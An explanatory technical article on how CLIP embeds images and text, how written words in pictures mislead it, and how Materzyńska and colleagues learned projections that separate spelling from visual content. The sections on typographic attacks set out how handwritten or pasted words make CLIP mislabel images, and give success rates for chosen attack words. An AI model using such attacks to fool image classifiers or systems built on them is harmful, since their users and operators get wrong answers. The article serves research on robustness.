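# Separating written words from visual objects in CLIP's embedding space

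## CLIP, its shared embedding space and the typographic attack

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI published in 2021. It converts images and pieces of text into vectors of the same length, each an ordered list of several hundred numbers. These vectors are called embeddings, and the space that contains both kinds is CLIP's shared embedding space. Training places the embedding of a dog photograph close to that of the phrase "a photo of a dog" and farther from those of phrases about other things. A program can label or search pictures by measuring how close their embeddings are to the embedding of a phrase.

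Written words in a picture can make CLIP misclassify it. OpenAI's researchers photographed an apple with and without a handwritten note that read "iPod", and CLIP classified the apple with the note as an iPod. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) gives the word as "iPad", but the note reads "iPod" in the photograph that The Decoder reproduced. A person can easily tell the fruit from the word. The question is whether a simple operation on CLIP's embedding can also separate them, so that the embedding no longer changes with the spelling of words in the picture but still changes with what the objects look like.

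### Two encoders and one loss

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from an image encoder and a text encoder, each ending in a linear map into the shared space. For training, they collected 400 million images from the internet and used the text that accompanied them instead of labelling the images by hand. They searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, mostly common words and article titles from Wikipedia, and kept up to 20,000 pairs for each query.

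Their first attempt trained a network to predict the caption of an image word by word. It learned slowly, so they switched to an easier task: given a batch of images and a batch of texts, find out which text belongs to which image. This is contrastive training. The network computes the cosine similarity between every image embedding $u_i$ and every text embedding $v_j$ in the batch,

$$s_{ij} = \frac{u_i \cdot v_j}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert v_j \rVert},$$

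which is 1 when the two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular. With $N$ pairs there are $N^2$ similarities, of which $N$ belong to true pairs. The loss, a symmetric cross-entropy, is

$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[\log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}} + \log\frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ji}/\tau}}\right].$$

The first fraction is the probability the network assigns to the right text for image $i$, out of all the texts in the batch. The second is the probability it assigns to the right image for text $i$. Training lowers $L$ by pulling true pairs together and pushing the other combinations apart. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs. A network that assigns every candidate the same probability has a loss of $\ln 32{,}768$, about 10.4, and a perfect network has a loss close to 0.

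The learned temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. Radford and colleagues capped the factor $1/\tau$ at 100. At this cap, a text with similarity 0.30 gets $e^5$, or about 150, times the probability of a text with similarity 0.25. Gaps of this size matter because the similarities are modest. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) reports averages of 0.32 to 0.34 between images and their own captions in LAION-2B, a public collection of about two billion pairs. Adding something to a picture can therefore change CLIP's answer from correct to wrong, with high confidence in both cases, even if the embedding moves only a little.

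The loss depends only on whether images and captions are matched correctly. Web captions often repeat words visible in the picture, such as those on a label or book cover, so an image encoder that recognizes letters can use them to find the right caption. Written words also tend to appear near the objects they name, and Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that this is why the network comes to confuse words with objects.

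Counts from LAION-2B fit this account. Lin and colleagues ran text-recognition software on the collection and found text in 54.6% of the images. About 60% of those images had captions that repeated at least one of the words exactly. OpenAI trained CLIP on a different collection, and LAION-2B's makers had used OpenAI's CLIP to remove poorly matched image-caption pairs, which probably raised the share of images whose captions repeat their text. A training experiment by Lin and colleagues provides stronger evidence. They trained new CLIP models on subsets rich in captions that repeat the image's text, and these models became good at spotting text but lost most of their ability on other image-text tasks.

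### Zero-shot classification

CLIP can classify images given only the names of the classes, whereas a conventional image classifier learns a fixed list of classes from labelled examples. The user writes each name into a phrase such as "A photo of a dog." and the text encoder turns each phrase into an embedding. The image encoder embeds the picture, and the predicted class is the one whose phrase embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image embedding. This is called zero-shot classification because the classifier has not been trained on those classes. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, Radford and colleagues' best model reached 76.2% this way, matching the original ResNet-50, an established image network trained on 1.28 million labelled ImageNet pictures.

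Putting the class name in a phrase helps because a word on its own can be ambiguous. In ImageNet, for example, "crane" names both a bird class and a machine class. Putting the names into "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points.

CLIP can only output a name from the list of candidates, so the note can make it label the apple "iPod" only if "iPod" is on the list. An ordinary list of class names also has no entry for "an apple with a note on it that reads iPod". Each entry names a single thing, so CLIP has to label the picture as either the object it shows or the object named on the note.

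### From patches to an embedding

Radford and colleagues trained eight image encoders. Five were ResNets, an older convolutional design, and three were vision transformers. Most later work on written words in CLIP uses vision transformers.

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches. The largest of the three, in the version that takes images of 336 by 336 pixels, uses patches 14 pixels wide and so gets 24 × 24 = 576 of them. Each patch becomes a vector, a patch token. The network adds one extra vector, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image and serves to collect information about the whole. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, write the output of layer $i$ as a sum,

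$$l_i = l_{i-1} + \text{MHSA}(l_{i-1}) + \text{MLP}\big(\text{MHSA}(l_{i-1}) + l_{i-1}\big),$$

where MHSA stands for multi-head self-attention and MLP for a small network that processes each token by itself. Every layer thus adds something to what the earlier layers have put there. After the last layer, a linear map turns the final state of the class token into the image embedding.

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. For the class token, a head computes a weight for every token in the image, with the weights summing to 1, and adds a weighted average of vectors derived from those tokens. Since the MLP never mixes tokens, information about the letters on a note can reach the class token only through attention heads. One can therefore intervene on the finished embedding, without considering how it was produced, or inside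 the network, by finding the heads that carry this information.

### Neurons that respond to a thing and to its name

Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) took the first close look at how CLIP reads, in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They examined single neurons, the individual numbers that a layer computes, in the last convolutional layer of CLIP's ResNet encoders. One neuron responded to photographs of spiders and of people in Spider-Man costume, comic drawings of the character, and an image of the written word "spider". They called such neurons multimodal, after cells that neuroscientists found in the human brain in 2005. One of those cells responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. For comparison, they showed a neuron from Inception v1, an older image classifier, that responded to photographs of faces but hardly at all to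 drawings of faces or to text.

Many other CLIP neurons behaved like the Spider-Man one. A neuron for yellow also responded to the words "banana" and "lemon", and one for happiness responded both to smiles and to the word "joy". If the network contained only such neurons, it would be hard to separate reading from seeing, because a neuron that responds the same way to a spider and to the word "spider" doesn't distinguish between them. But in the same layer, Goh and colleagues also found what they called typographic neurons, which respond to spelling. One detected "-ing", and its response weakened roughly with the number of letters that would have to change to turn the string in the picture into "-ing". It worked across font sizes and on rotated text. They suspected that these neurons help the model represent words that it cannot fully read.

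The discovery of multimodal neurons led to a way to fool the model. According to the article's note on contributions, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and he proposed attacks with text after the team discovered that the model used text to classify images. A typographic attack writes a wrong label on or in an image so that the model names the word instead of the object. OpenAI pointed out that this requires only pen and paper. The text doesn't have to name the target. A neuron for finance responded to both piggy banks and a string of dollar signs, and dollar signs over a picture of a dog made CLIP classify it as a piggy bank.

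To measure how often the typographic attack works, Goh and colleagues pasted a short text eight times over each of 1,000 ImageNet photographs, always at the same positions and in the same style. They found the texts by looking for neurons sensitive to particular words and by trying short class names. An attack counted as a success if it changed the model's top answer from another class to the target class. Before the attacks, the model classified 74.2% of the images correctly.

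| Text added | Target class | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| trash | waste container | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| shark | great white shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| meow | Siamese cat | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| dollar signs | piggy bank | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The success rates vary widely, and the texts were found by searching for effective ones, so the rates do not indicate how well an arbitrary word would work. They were measured with linear probes, which are linear classifiers trained on the network's internal vectors, here with ImageNet's labels. This test does not use CLIP's text encoder, so the confusion already exists on the image side, before any comparison with a class name.

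These findings date from 2021 and concern the first CLIP models, but newer models have the same weakness. For *SCAM* (2025), Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues photographed objects next to sticky notes with unrelated words and tested 99 CLIP-type models, which lost 26 percentage points of accuracy on average. OpenAI's original models did worst. Liu and colleagues (2026) also found the effect in five models from OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation, but those models come from a 2023 paper, so the result is weak evidence about encoders trained since. The flaw also affects systems built on CLIP. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) describes CLIP models as the visual front end of many current systems that answer questions about images, and reports that changing only the encoder made several of these systems more accurate under attack.

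### What it would mean to separate the two linearly

An image embedding from ViT-B/32, the smallest of OpenAI's vision transformers, has 512 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 512 dimensions. A subspace is a flat part of that space that passes through the origin, as a line or a plane through the origin does in three dimensions. One describes a subspace of $k$ dimensions by an orthonormal basis: $k$ vectors of length 1, each perpendicular to all the others, from which one can build every point of the subspace by scaling and adding. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $B$, so that $B^\top B = I$, the orthogonal projection of an embedding $x$ onto the subspace is

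$$Px = BB^\top x.$$

The projection $Px$ is the point in the subspace nearest to $x$. It drops the remainder, $x - Px$, which is perpendicular to the subspace.

An invented four-dimensional space shows how this could work for the apple. The first two coordinates record how much a thing looks like an apple and like an iPod, and the last two record how much the picture contains the spelling "apple" and the spelling "iPod". The text "apple" has to match both pictures of apples and pictures of the word, so its embedding is (1, 0, 1, 0), and the embedding of "iPod" is (0, 1, 0, 1). The apple with the note might be (0.6, 0, 0, 0.8), with the large black letters counting slightly more than the fruit. Its cosine similarity is then 0.42 to "apple" and 0.57 to "iPod", so CLIP labels the picture "iPod". Projecting all three vectors onto the first two coordinates turns the picture into (0.6, 0) and the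 texts into (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the similarity to "apple" rises to 1 and the similarity to "iPod" falls to 0. Projecting onto the last two coordinates instead gives "iPod", which is correct if the task is to read the note.

Spelling and appearance are linearly separable if CLIP's actual embedding contains two subspaces, each carrying one kind of information and nothing about the other. The same two projections must work for every picture. The directions will not line up with the embedding's coordinates, so they have to be found from data. Materzyńska and colleagues set out to do this in 2022 with two learned projections.

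There is some reason to expect that written words can be partly separated from visual objects in CLIP's embedding space. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) pasted wrong class names onto ImageNet pictures and trained two linear probes on the class token, one to identify the pasted word and the other the object. At the last layer, the word probe was more than 99% accurate in every OpenCLIP model they tested. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the layers. A linear classifier can thus identify both the word and the object from the same vector.

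That is a weaker property than separation, however, because two directions can both be readable and still overlap. If the direction for a spelling is at 60 degrees to the direction for an appearance, half the strength of the spelling signal shows up along the appearance direction, and projecting out the spelling direction shortens the appearance signal by 13%. The multimodal neurons are a reason to expect such overlap. A word may also shift the embedding in different directions depending on the object beside it, in which case a single fixed projection would remove only part of the shift.

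## What unmodified CLIP does with pictures of words

If spelling and appearance overlap in CLIP's embedding, the overlap should affect how the model handles images that contain only a word. Before training any projection, Materzyńska and colleagues ran two experiments with such images, each showing a string on a white background. They compared the word images first with photographs of the things the words name, and then with the same strings as typed text. The first result suggests that the image encoder connects a written word with its meaning, while the second suggests that it can read strings that have no meaning.

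### Photographs matched to their written names

In their first experiment, Materzyńska and colleagues did not use CLIP's text encoder, which embeds the class names in ordinary zero-shot classification. They rendered each class name as an image of the word, embedded that image with the image encoder, and assigned each photograph the class whose word image had the most similar embedding. A photograph of a playground counts as correct if its closest word image is "playground". They used photographs from ImageNet and Places365, a collection of scene photographs in 365 classes.

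| Method (ViT-B/32) | Places365 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Typed class names, with prompt engineering | 39.47% | 63.36% |
| Typed class names, without prompt engineering | 37.25% | 56.72% |
| Word images of class names | 15.58% | 10.58% |
| Chance | 0.27% | 0.10% |

Chance accuracy is 1/365 for Places365 and 1/1000 for ImageNet, though the paper's table swaps these two baselines, apparently by mistake. The word images are 57 times as accurate as chance on Places365 and 106 times on ImageNet, but only 42% and 19% as accurate as typed names without prompt engineering.

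Part of the shortfall may come from comparing images with images at all. *IsoCLIP* (2026) analyses CLIP's loss and finds that it ties images to texts but never ties one image to another. The only image-with-image term fixes the length of each image's own embedding. Suppose a photograph $u$ and a word image $v$ both have similarity 0.3 to the typed word $t$, with all three vectors scaled to length 1. Then

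$$u = 0.3\,t + a, \qquad v = 0.3\,t + b, \qquad u \cdot v = 0.09 + a \cdot b,$$

where $a$ and $b$ are perpendicular to $t$ and have length 0.95. Their shared closeness to the text contributes only 0.09 to the similarity between the two images. The term $a \cdot b$ can lie anywhere between −0.91 and 0.91, and the loss doesn't control it directly.

The value 0.3 is realistic. For OpenAI's CLIP, Lin and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.317 between word images and the words they show, about the same as between web pictures and their captions. If the typed form of a wrong class name has similarity 0.2 to the photograph, the same calculation gives its word image a similarity of $0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.06$, only 0.03 less than the right word image. Other differences between the word images can easily outweigh that gap. An encoder that had learned nothing about how photographs and word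 images relate, except to place both near the same texts, could therefore score well above chance but well below ordinary zero-shot classification.

*Cross the Gap* (2025) examined SLIP, a variant of CLIP whose loss includes an image-to-image term, and found that its image-to-image similarities were better aligned. But that term pulls together two altered copies of the same picture. It doesn't train the network to place a playground near the word "playground", so SLIP wouldn't necessarily score better on this test.

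CLIP could also get some answers right by matching letters, without using the word's meaning. Photographs of places often include signs, such as "bakery" over a bakery's door, and Materzyńska and colleagues describe no step that removed such photographs from the test. Signs might help explain why Places365 holds up better than ImageNet, though ImageNet also has many classes with obscure names, such as dog breeds. Signs probably don't account for the whole effect, since it seems unlikely that one ImageNet photograph in ten legibly shows its own class name. Rerunning the test on photographs without text would show how much of the effect comes from signs.

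### Reading strings that mean nothing

In their second experiment, Materzyńska and colleagues used the text encoder again. They took 20,000 real English words and made 20,000 nonsense strings, each with three to eight random Latin letters. Each word and nonsense string appeared both as an image and as typed text, and the task was to find one form given the other. Retrieval accuracy is the share of cases in which the correct match ranks first among all candidates.

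| Strings | Text to image | Image to text | Candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real words | 91.46% | 76.38% | 20,000 |
| Nonsense strings | 79.19% | 61.77% | 20,000 |
| Both together | 75.97% | 60.66% | 40,000 |

Chance accuracy is 0.005% with 20,000 candidates. A later run used 20,258 strings of each kind, now up to ten letters long. Its image-to-text accuracy was almost the same as in the earlier run, at 76.27% for real words and 61.88% for nonsense.

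There are about 217 billion strings of three to eight letters, so CLIP's training data can have included only a tiny fraction of them. For an unfamiliar string like "vfnpcd", the image encoder must build its embedding from smaller parts, such as letters or groups of letters, and the text encoder must build a matching embedding from the typed version. OpenAI's researchers found neurons for letter groups such as "-ing" in another CLIP model, and neurons like these would help with this.

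However, a model can pass this test without perfect spelling, because random strings have little in common. Recognizing only four letters of a string and their positions would leave, on average, fewer than 0.05 wrong candidates of the 20,000. The 61.77% is therefore good evidence that CLIP recognizes letters, but much weaker evidence that it recognizes all of them in the right order.

English words are harder to tell apart by their letters than random strings, because so many differ in a single letter. CLIP still does 14.6 percentage points better on English words, so it must have learned something about particular words beyond the alphabet. This could come from repeated exposure rather than meaning, since both encoders have processed these words, or at least their common fragments, many times. But word frequency alone doesn't explain the difference well. When Lin and colleagues grouped word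 images by how common the word was, CLIP's similarities were slightly higher for the rarer words. They also found higher similarities for longer words, which they tentatively attributed to the way the text encoder splits words into pieces. They measured average similarity, not how often the right word ranks first, so their result bears only indirectly on the 14.6-point difference.

In the last row of the table, image-to-text accuracy averaged over real words and nonsense strings is 69.1% when each kind has its own list of candidates and 60.7% when the lists are merged. A match that ranks first in its own list can lose that place in the merged list only to a string of the other kind, so in about 8% of cases a nonsense string displaced a real word or the reverse. This would rarely happen if CLIP kept familiar words in one part of the embedding space and spelled-out strings in another. CLIP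 seems to read both kinds with the same mechanism and to represent familiar words more distinctly.

Text-to-image accuracy is 15 to 17 points higher than image-to-text accuracy in every row, although both use the same similarities. Materzyńska and colleagues don't discuss the gap. A likely reason is that some typed strings are fairly close to word images in general. Such a string can rank above the correct one in many searches that start from an image. In a search that starts from the string itself, its general closeness raises every image's score by about the same amount, which doesn't change the ranking.

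A third measurement on unmodified CLIP allows a fairer comparison between spelling and meaning. Materzyńska and colleagues pasted strings onto ImageNet photographs and used the image encoder alone to search for the word image with the same string. The correct image ranked first among 20,258 candidates in 98.87% of cases for real words and 95.64% for nonsense strings. Matching by meaning, also between images, found the right word image in 10.58% of cases among only 1,000 candidates. Spelling is easier to match because the same letter shapes appear in both pictures, but the difference is too large to be explained by the loss providing no direct training for image-to-image comparison. Two pictures containing the same word are close in CLIP's embedding, while a picture of a thing is only slightly closer to its written name than to some other word.

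### Does the meaning of the added word matter?

Lemesle, Sawayama and colleagues (2022), in *Language-biased image classification*, applied a method from psychology to the same question. People naming a picture with a word printed over it can't fully ignore the word, and how much it disturbs them depends on how the word's category relates to the picture's. Psychologists call this picture-word interference and take it as a sign that reading and seeing interact closely in the human mind.

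The same reasoning applies to CLIP. If the image encoder represents the meaning of a written word in the same way as the look of the object, then writing "cat" on a photograph of a dog should have a different effect from writing "truck" on it. If the encoder merely reads the word and the reading overrides the picture, then the relation between the two should make no difference. Lemesle and colleagues put each of 150 words on each of 274 images, which gave 41,100 pictures. Some words named broad categories, such as "animal", and others named more specific ones, such as "dog". They then counted how often the word changed CLIP's label.

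The words distorted classification at both category levels, but the effect did not depend on how a word's meaning related to the picture. Lemesle and colleagues concluded that CLIP's visual processing does not use a shared representation for word meanings and images, even though the word strongly dominates the decision when both are present.

When Materzyńska and colleagues pasted random strings, half of them nonsense, onto ImageNet photographs, unmodified CLIP's zero-shot accuracy fell from 56.72% to 33.04%. Some of that loss may come from letters covering the object. But much of it evidently occurs even when the string is unrelated to the picture, and often when the string has no meaning at all.

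"Not shared" is too strong if taken literally, because CLIP matches photographs to word images well above chance, which is hard to explain if the two have nothing in common. The interference test is also poorly suited to detecting a weak link. It registers only whether the label switches, and a word that dominates the decision can hide the effect of its relation to the picture. An advantage of a few hundredths in similarity is enough to lift the matching test far above chance, but it could have no visible effect next to the much stronger match between a written word and the same word in the list of labels. Materzyńska and colleagues describe the work of Lemesle and colleagues as consistent with their own findings. That description clearly fits the results for nonsense strings, but it fits those for photographs only if the conclusion is read as "mostly not shared".

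### Shared meaning, co-occurrence and letters

The multimodal neurons are the most direct evidence that some part of the network responds similarly to a thing and its name, since a single neuron's activation rises for both a spider and the word "spider". They give little indication of how large that part is, and they come from an inner layer of a ResNet, whereas Materzyńska and colleagues tested the final embedding of a vision transformer. One neuron responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, which suggests that "meaning" may be too narrow a word for the link. The two belong to the same topic and probably appear with similar captions, but a dollar sign doesn't name a piggy bank.

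Lin and colleagues traced the link back to such captions in two ways. First, they used software to paint over words in LAION-2B pictures that also appeared in the caption. The average similarity between picture and caption, measured with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When they instead painted over similar areas chosen without regard to the picture's own text, it was 0.334. At CLIP's highest temperature factor, the 0.035 difference between these two results changes the odds between two captions about thirtyfold. So a good part of the match comes from the letters even in ordinary web pictures, where the text usually agrees with the content. In some pictures the similarity rose without the text, because the words had nothing to do with what the caption described.

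They then trained a CLIP model on 107 million LAION-2B pairs, leaving out every image with detectable text. The average similarity between word images and their words was 0.163 in this model, against 0.317 in OpenAI's. The new model was also weaker overall, with 52.6% on ImageNet against 63.3%, but a third model suggests that this doesn't fully explain the lower similarity. That model, trained on 128 million unfiltered pairs, reached only 17.6% on ImageNet, yet its similarity for word images was 0.268. Similarities from different models are not strictly comparable, but the pattern suggests that CLIP learns to read from pictures that contain writing, not as a by-product of learning to see.

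Co-occurrence and shared meaning are compatible explanations here. A photograph of a playground and a photograph of a sign that reads "playground" may both have captions containing that word, and the loss pulls both toward the same text embedding. Co-occurrence in the data then produces a shared direction in the embedding. It is still unclear whether the link extends beyond the exact word. Matching photographs to word images of synonyms, or of names that rarely appear in writing near the object, would test meaning better than matching them to class names.

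*MIEB* (Xiao, Chung et al., 2025), a large benchmark for image embeddings, renders sentences as images and checks whether an image encoder's similarities between them follow human ratings of how close the sentences are in meaning. On a scale where 100 is a perfect rank correlation, OpenAI's ViT-L/14 scored 64.5. DINOv2 and MoCo-v3, two encoders trained on images without any text, scored 13 and 14, so the look of the rendered sentences alone doesn't explain CLIP's score. But sentences with similar meanings tend to share words, so an encoder that recognized words without understanding them would also match some of the human ratings. The test also compares text only with other text, so it doesn't show whether the written word "dog" lies near pictures of dogs.

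Of these observations, the retrieval of nonsense strings most clearly isolates letter recognition. It is also the most encouraging for a linear separation, because a code that works for strings without a visual counterpart cannot consist entirely of directions for objects. But CLIP also matches photographs to word images, which could make this separation harder. If the small component they share lies along directions needed to represent photographs, a projection that removes every trace of the written word "playground" will also remove something from pictures of playgrounds.

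## How the spelling and visual projections are learned

Removing spelling from CLIP's embeddings requires finding the directions that encode it. Ordinary web pictures are poorly suited to this because the words in them often name what the pictures show. Materzyńska and colleagues therefore made their own pictures, in which the words are unrelated to the objects, and used them to train two projections. The "learn to spell" projection is meant to keep written words and discard the appearance of objects, and its output space is the spelling subspace. The "forget to spell" projection is meant to do the reverse, and its output space is the visual subspace.

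### Photographs with random words on them

Each training example is a tuple of five parts, built around one photograph from ImageNet:

- $x_i$, the photograph, for example of a dog
- $y_i$, its class name as typed text, in the phrase "an image of a dog"
- $y_t$, a typed string, for example "river", without any phrase around it
- $x_t$, the word image of that string, on a white background
- $x_{it}$, the photograph with the string drawn on it

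The string is drawn at random, so it carries no information about the photograph. If the tuples cover the whole ImageNet training set of 1.28 million pictures, a typical class appears with more than a thousand different strings. $x_{it}$ reliably shares only the letters with $x_t$ and only the scene with $x_i$.

Half of the tuples use English words. Materzyńska and colleagues took a corpus of 202,587 lower-case words of three to ten letters and set aside 20,258 for validation, leaving 182,329 for training, so none of the validation words are used in training. The other half use nonsense strings, also of three to ten letters, with every length equally likely. The nonsense strings keep the projection from matching word images to typed strings by meaning instead of by letters.

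The training and validation sets probably share some of the shortest nonsense strings. There are only 17,576 three-letter strings, and about 80,000 of the training tuples would contain one, so nearly all of them would appear in training. If four-letter strings are included, roughly one in seven validation strings would also appear in training, unless the researchers filtered out repeats. The overlap shouldn't inflate the scores much, since the trained part of the model is far too small to memorize hundreds of thousands of strings.

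### One matrix on top of a frozen network

That trained part is a single matrix $W$. CLIP itself, in the ViT-B/32 version with 512-number embeddings, stays as it is. Materzyńska and colleagues ran its two encoders over the tuples in advance, so that training only had to work with finished vectors. The same $W$ multiplies image embeddings and text embeddings, and the similarity of two embeddings $a$ and $b$ becomes

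$$\cos_W(a,b) = \frac{(Wa)\cdot(Wb)}{\lVert Wa\rVert\,\lVert Wb\rVert} = \frac{a^\top W^\top W\, b}{\lVert Wa\rVert\,\lVert Wb\rVert}.$$

With 64 output dimensions, $W$ contains 64 × 512 = 32,768 numbers. It acts on the existing embedding, not on the pictures, so it can only change how much each direction counts in a comparison and can't add an ability to read. If CLIP matches words better after the projection, the embedding already contained the information about the letters, and something else in it was interfering with the comparison.

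The last step of CLIP's own encoders has nearly the same form. *IsoCLIP* writes CLIP's similarity using a matrix $W_i$ for images and a matrix $W_t$ for texts, each applied to its encoder's output before this step. One can therefore multiply each of them by the learned matrix $W$ once, then use $WW_i$ and $WW_t$ in their place. The projected model then takes no more compute to run than the original.

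Materzyńska and colleagues used a contrastive loss rather than a linear probe, the more usual tool for finding out what a vector contains. A probe has one output for each class it has learned, so a probe trained on 182,329 words has no output for a new word or an arbitrary string. A contrastive loss only requires that two things belonging together end up close, so it works for any string that one can type and draw.

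### Six comparisons

The five parts of a tuple can be paired in ten ways, and the method uses six of them. For each pair, the loss is the symmetric cross-entropy from CLIP's training, applied to projected embeddings in batches of 128. For instance, the loss $L_4$ is low if every word image in the batch is closest to its own typed string and every string is closest to its own word image.

| Loss | Pair | Sign for spelling | In final spelling model | Sign for visual | In final visual model |
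|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_1$ | photograph with word $x_{it}$, same photograph without it $x_i$ | − | yes | + | yes |
| $L_2$ | photograph $x_i$, class text $y_i$ | − | no | + | yes |
| $L_3$ | photograph with word $x_{it}$, typed string $y_t$ | + | yes | − | no |
| $L_4$ | word image $x_t$, typed string $y_t$ | + | yes | − | no |
| $L_5$ | photograph with word $x_{it}$, word image $x_t$ | + | yes | − | yes |
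| $L_6$ | photograph with word $x_{it}$, class text $y_i$ | − | no | + | yes |

The paper states which pairs serve reading and which serve seeing, but its running text numbers only one of them, the photograph with and without the word (task 1). The numbering of the other five is inferred from the ablations, in which Materzyńska and colleagues trained the projections with different sets of losses. When they used $L_5$ to push pairs apart in the visual projection, its accuracy at matching a photograph containing a word to the right word image fell from 21.2% to 9.1%. Adding $L_3$ in the same way didn't lower it further, which suggests that $L_5$ is the loss for that pair. Similar comparisons distinguish $L_2$ from $L_6$, and $L_4$ is the only loss they used to tune the projection for matching word images to typed strings. If part of this inference is wrong, two losses within the reading group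 or within the seeing group would swap numbers.

Two of the six pairs, those of $L_1$ and $L_5$, each consist of two images, so they train the projection directly on image-to-image comparisons, which CLIP's own loss does not include.

Drawing "river" on the photograph of the dog shifts its embedding from $x_i$ to $x_{it}$. For the visual projection, $L_1$ is low if the shifted embedding is still closer to the original dog photograph than to the 127 other photographs in the batch. The loss therefore favours directions along which adding a word moves the embedding little but changing the photograph moves it a lot.

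### Two totals with opposite signs

The two total losses contain the same six terms with the signs reversed. Let $L_{\text{read}} = L_3 + L_4 + L_5$ be the sum over the pairs that share a string, and $L_{\text{see}} = L_1 + L_2 + L_6$ the sum over the pairs that share an object. The totals are then

$$L_{\text{spell}} = L_{\text{read}} - L_{\text{see}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(W),$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_{\text{see}} - L_{\text{read}} + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(W).$$

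The term $\mathcal{R}(W)$ is a penalty on the shape of the matrix $W$, with weight $\gamma$. Training lowers the total, which pulls pairs with a plus sign together and pushes pairs with a minus sign apart.

Pushing pairs apart differs from removing the information that matches them. A projection with no information about which photograph belongs to which class text would give all 128 candidates the same probability, and its loss would be $\ln 128$, about 4.85. A term with a minus sign keeps rewarding the projection beyond that point for rating wrong candidates above the right one, which requires information about which one is right. The spelling projection with all six terms shows this effect. It gave the correct class for only 0.01% of unaltered ImageNet photographs, although guessing among a thousand classes would give 0.1%. A score that far below chance means that the projection still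 contains some information about the object, but that information lowers the correct class's ranking.

This may be one reason why the full losses didn't work best. Materzyńska and colleagues chose their final models by experiment, and the totals they ended up with are shorter:

$$L_{\text{spell}} = -L_1 + L_3 + L_4 + L_5 + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(W),$$

$$L_{\text{forget}} = L_1 + L_2 + L_6 - L_5 + \gamma\,\mathcal{R}(W).$$

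Each keeps all three of its pulling terms and only one pushing term.

Even that one term makes little difference to the spelling projection. Adding $-L_1$ to the three pulling terms changed the accuracy on each of the reading tasks by less than 0.1 percentage points. Adding $-L_6$ and $-L_2$ as well lowered the accuracy at matching word images of English words to typed text by almost 8 points. The projection seems to drop objects without being trained to, evidently because a small subspace chosen for telling strings apart has little room for anything else. When trained with $L_4$ alone, only on word images and typed strings, it identified the object in fewer than 1% of ordinary photographs.

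With only $L_1$, the visual projection learned to ignore added words but lost much of CLIP's ability to classify photographs, which is not surprising because $L_1$ doesn't use class names. Adding $L_6$ and $L_2$ raised its accuracy on unaltered ImageNet photographs by about 10 points, but also restored some of its ability to match photographs containing a word to the right word image. Adding $-L_5$ more than halved that ability and lowered ImageNet accuracy by about one point. The last two terms, $-L_3$ and $-L_4$, removed most of the remaining match between word images and typed strings, but they lowered ImageNet accuracy by another 0.8 points, and the final model omits them.

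$L_2$ and $L_6$ also have a small flaw. With a thousand classes and 128 photographs in a batch, about 12% of the photographs share their class with another in the same batch. Their class texts are identical, but the loss counts one of the two as wrong. This problem is rare in CLIP's original training, because two web captions are seldom the same.

Materzyńska and colleagues trained the projections for one pass through the data, which took about 10,000 steps with 1.28 million tuples in batches of 128. They used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, with an initial learning rate of 0.0001 that halved every 4,000 steps, ending at a quarter of its initial value. They set the penalty weight $\gamma$ to 0.5.

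### The orthogonality penalty

The penalty is

$$\mathcal{R}(W) = \lVert I - WW^\top \rVert,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. Suppose that $W$ has $k$ rows of 512 numbers each, called $w_1$ to $w_k$. Then $WW^\top$ is a $k \times k$ table of the dot products between rows. If the norm is the usual one for matrices, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, the penalty squared is

$$\sum_{m} \big(1 - \lVert w_m\rVert^2\big)^2 + \sum_{m \neq n} (w_m \cdot w_n)^2.$$

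It is zero exactly when every row has length 1 and is perpendicular to all the others. The rows then form an orthonormal basis of a $k$-dimensional subspace. Multiplying an embedding by $W$ gives the coordinates of its orthogonal projection onto that subspace, and the cosine between two such coordinate vectors equals the cosine between the projections.

The paper, however, gives the size of $W$ as 512 × 64. Taken literally, this makes $WW^\top$ a 512 × 512 matrix of rank 64 at most, which can't equal the identity. The penalty would never fall below $\sqrt{512-64}$, about 21.2. The lowest value would still belong to matrices with 64 orthonormal columns, because

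$$\lVert I_{512} - WW^\top\rVert^2 = \lVert I_{64} - W^\top W\rVert^2 + 448,$$

so both readings favour the same subspaces. They differ in strength. Near the minimum, a departure from orthonormality of size 1 adds 1 to the penalty in the 64 × 512 reading and only about 0.02 in the literal one. The paper most likely just lists the input size first, and $W$ has 64 rows in the formula.

The contrastive losses depend only on cosines, which stay the same when $W$ as a whole is scaled but change with the relative weight of directions. Without the penalty, training could therefore enlarge the few directions that best sort the training pairs until the rest hardly affect the cosines. The penalty prevents this by keeping directions inside the subspace at the weight they had in CLIP and removing directions perpendicular to it. Without the penalty, both projections did worse at their own tasks, and the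 visual one lost most of its usefulness.

Once the rows are orthonormal, only the subspace they span is left to learn. Rotating the 64 output coordinates changes no cosine, so no single row stands for a letter or a word, and inspecting rows individually would be of little use. Choosing a $k$-dimensional subspace involves $k(512-k)$ degrees of freedom, which is 28,672 for $k=64$ and 65,536 for $k=256$.

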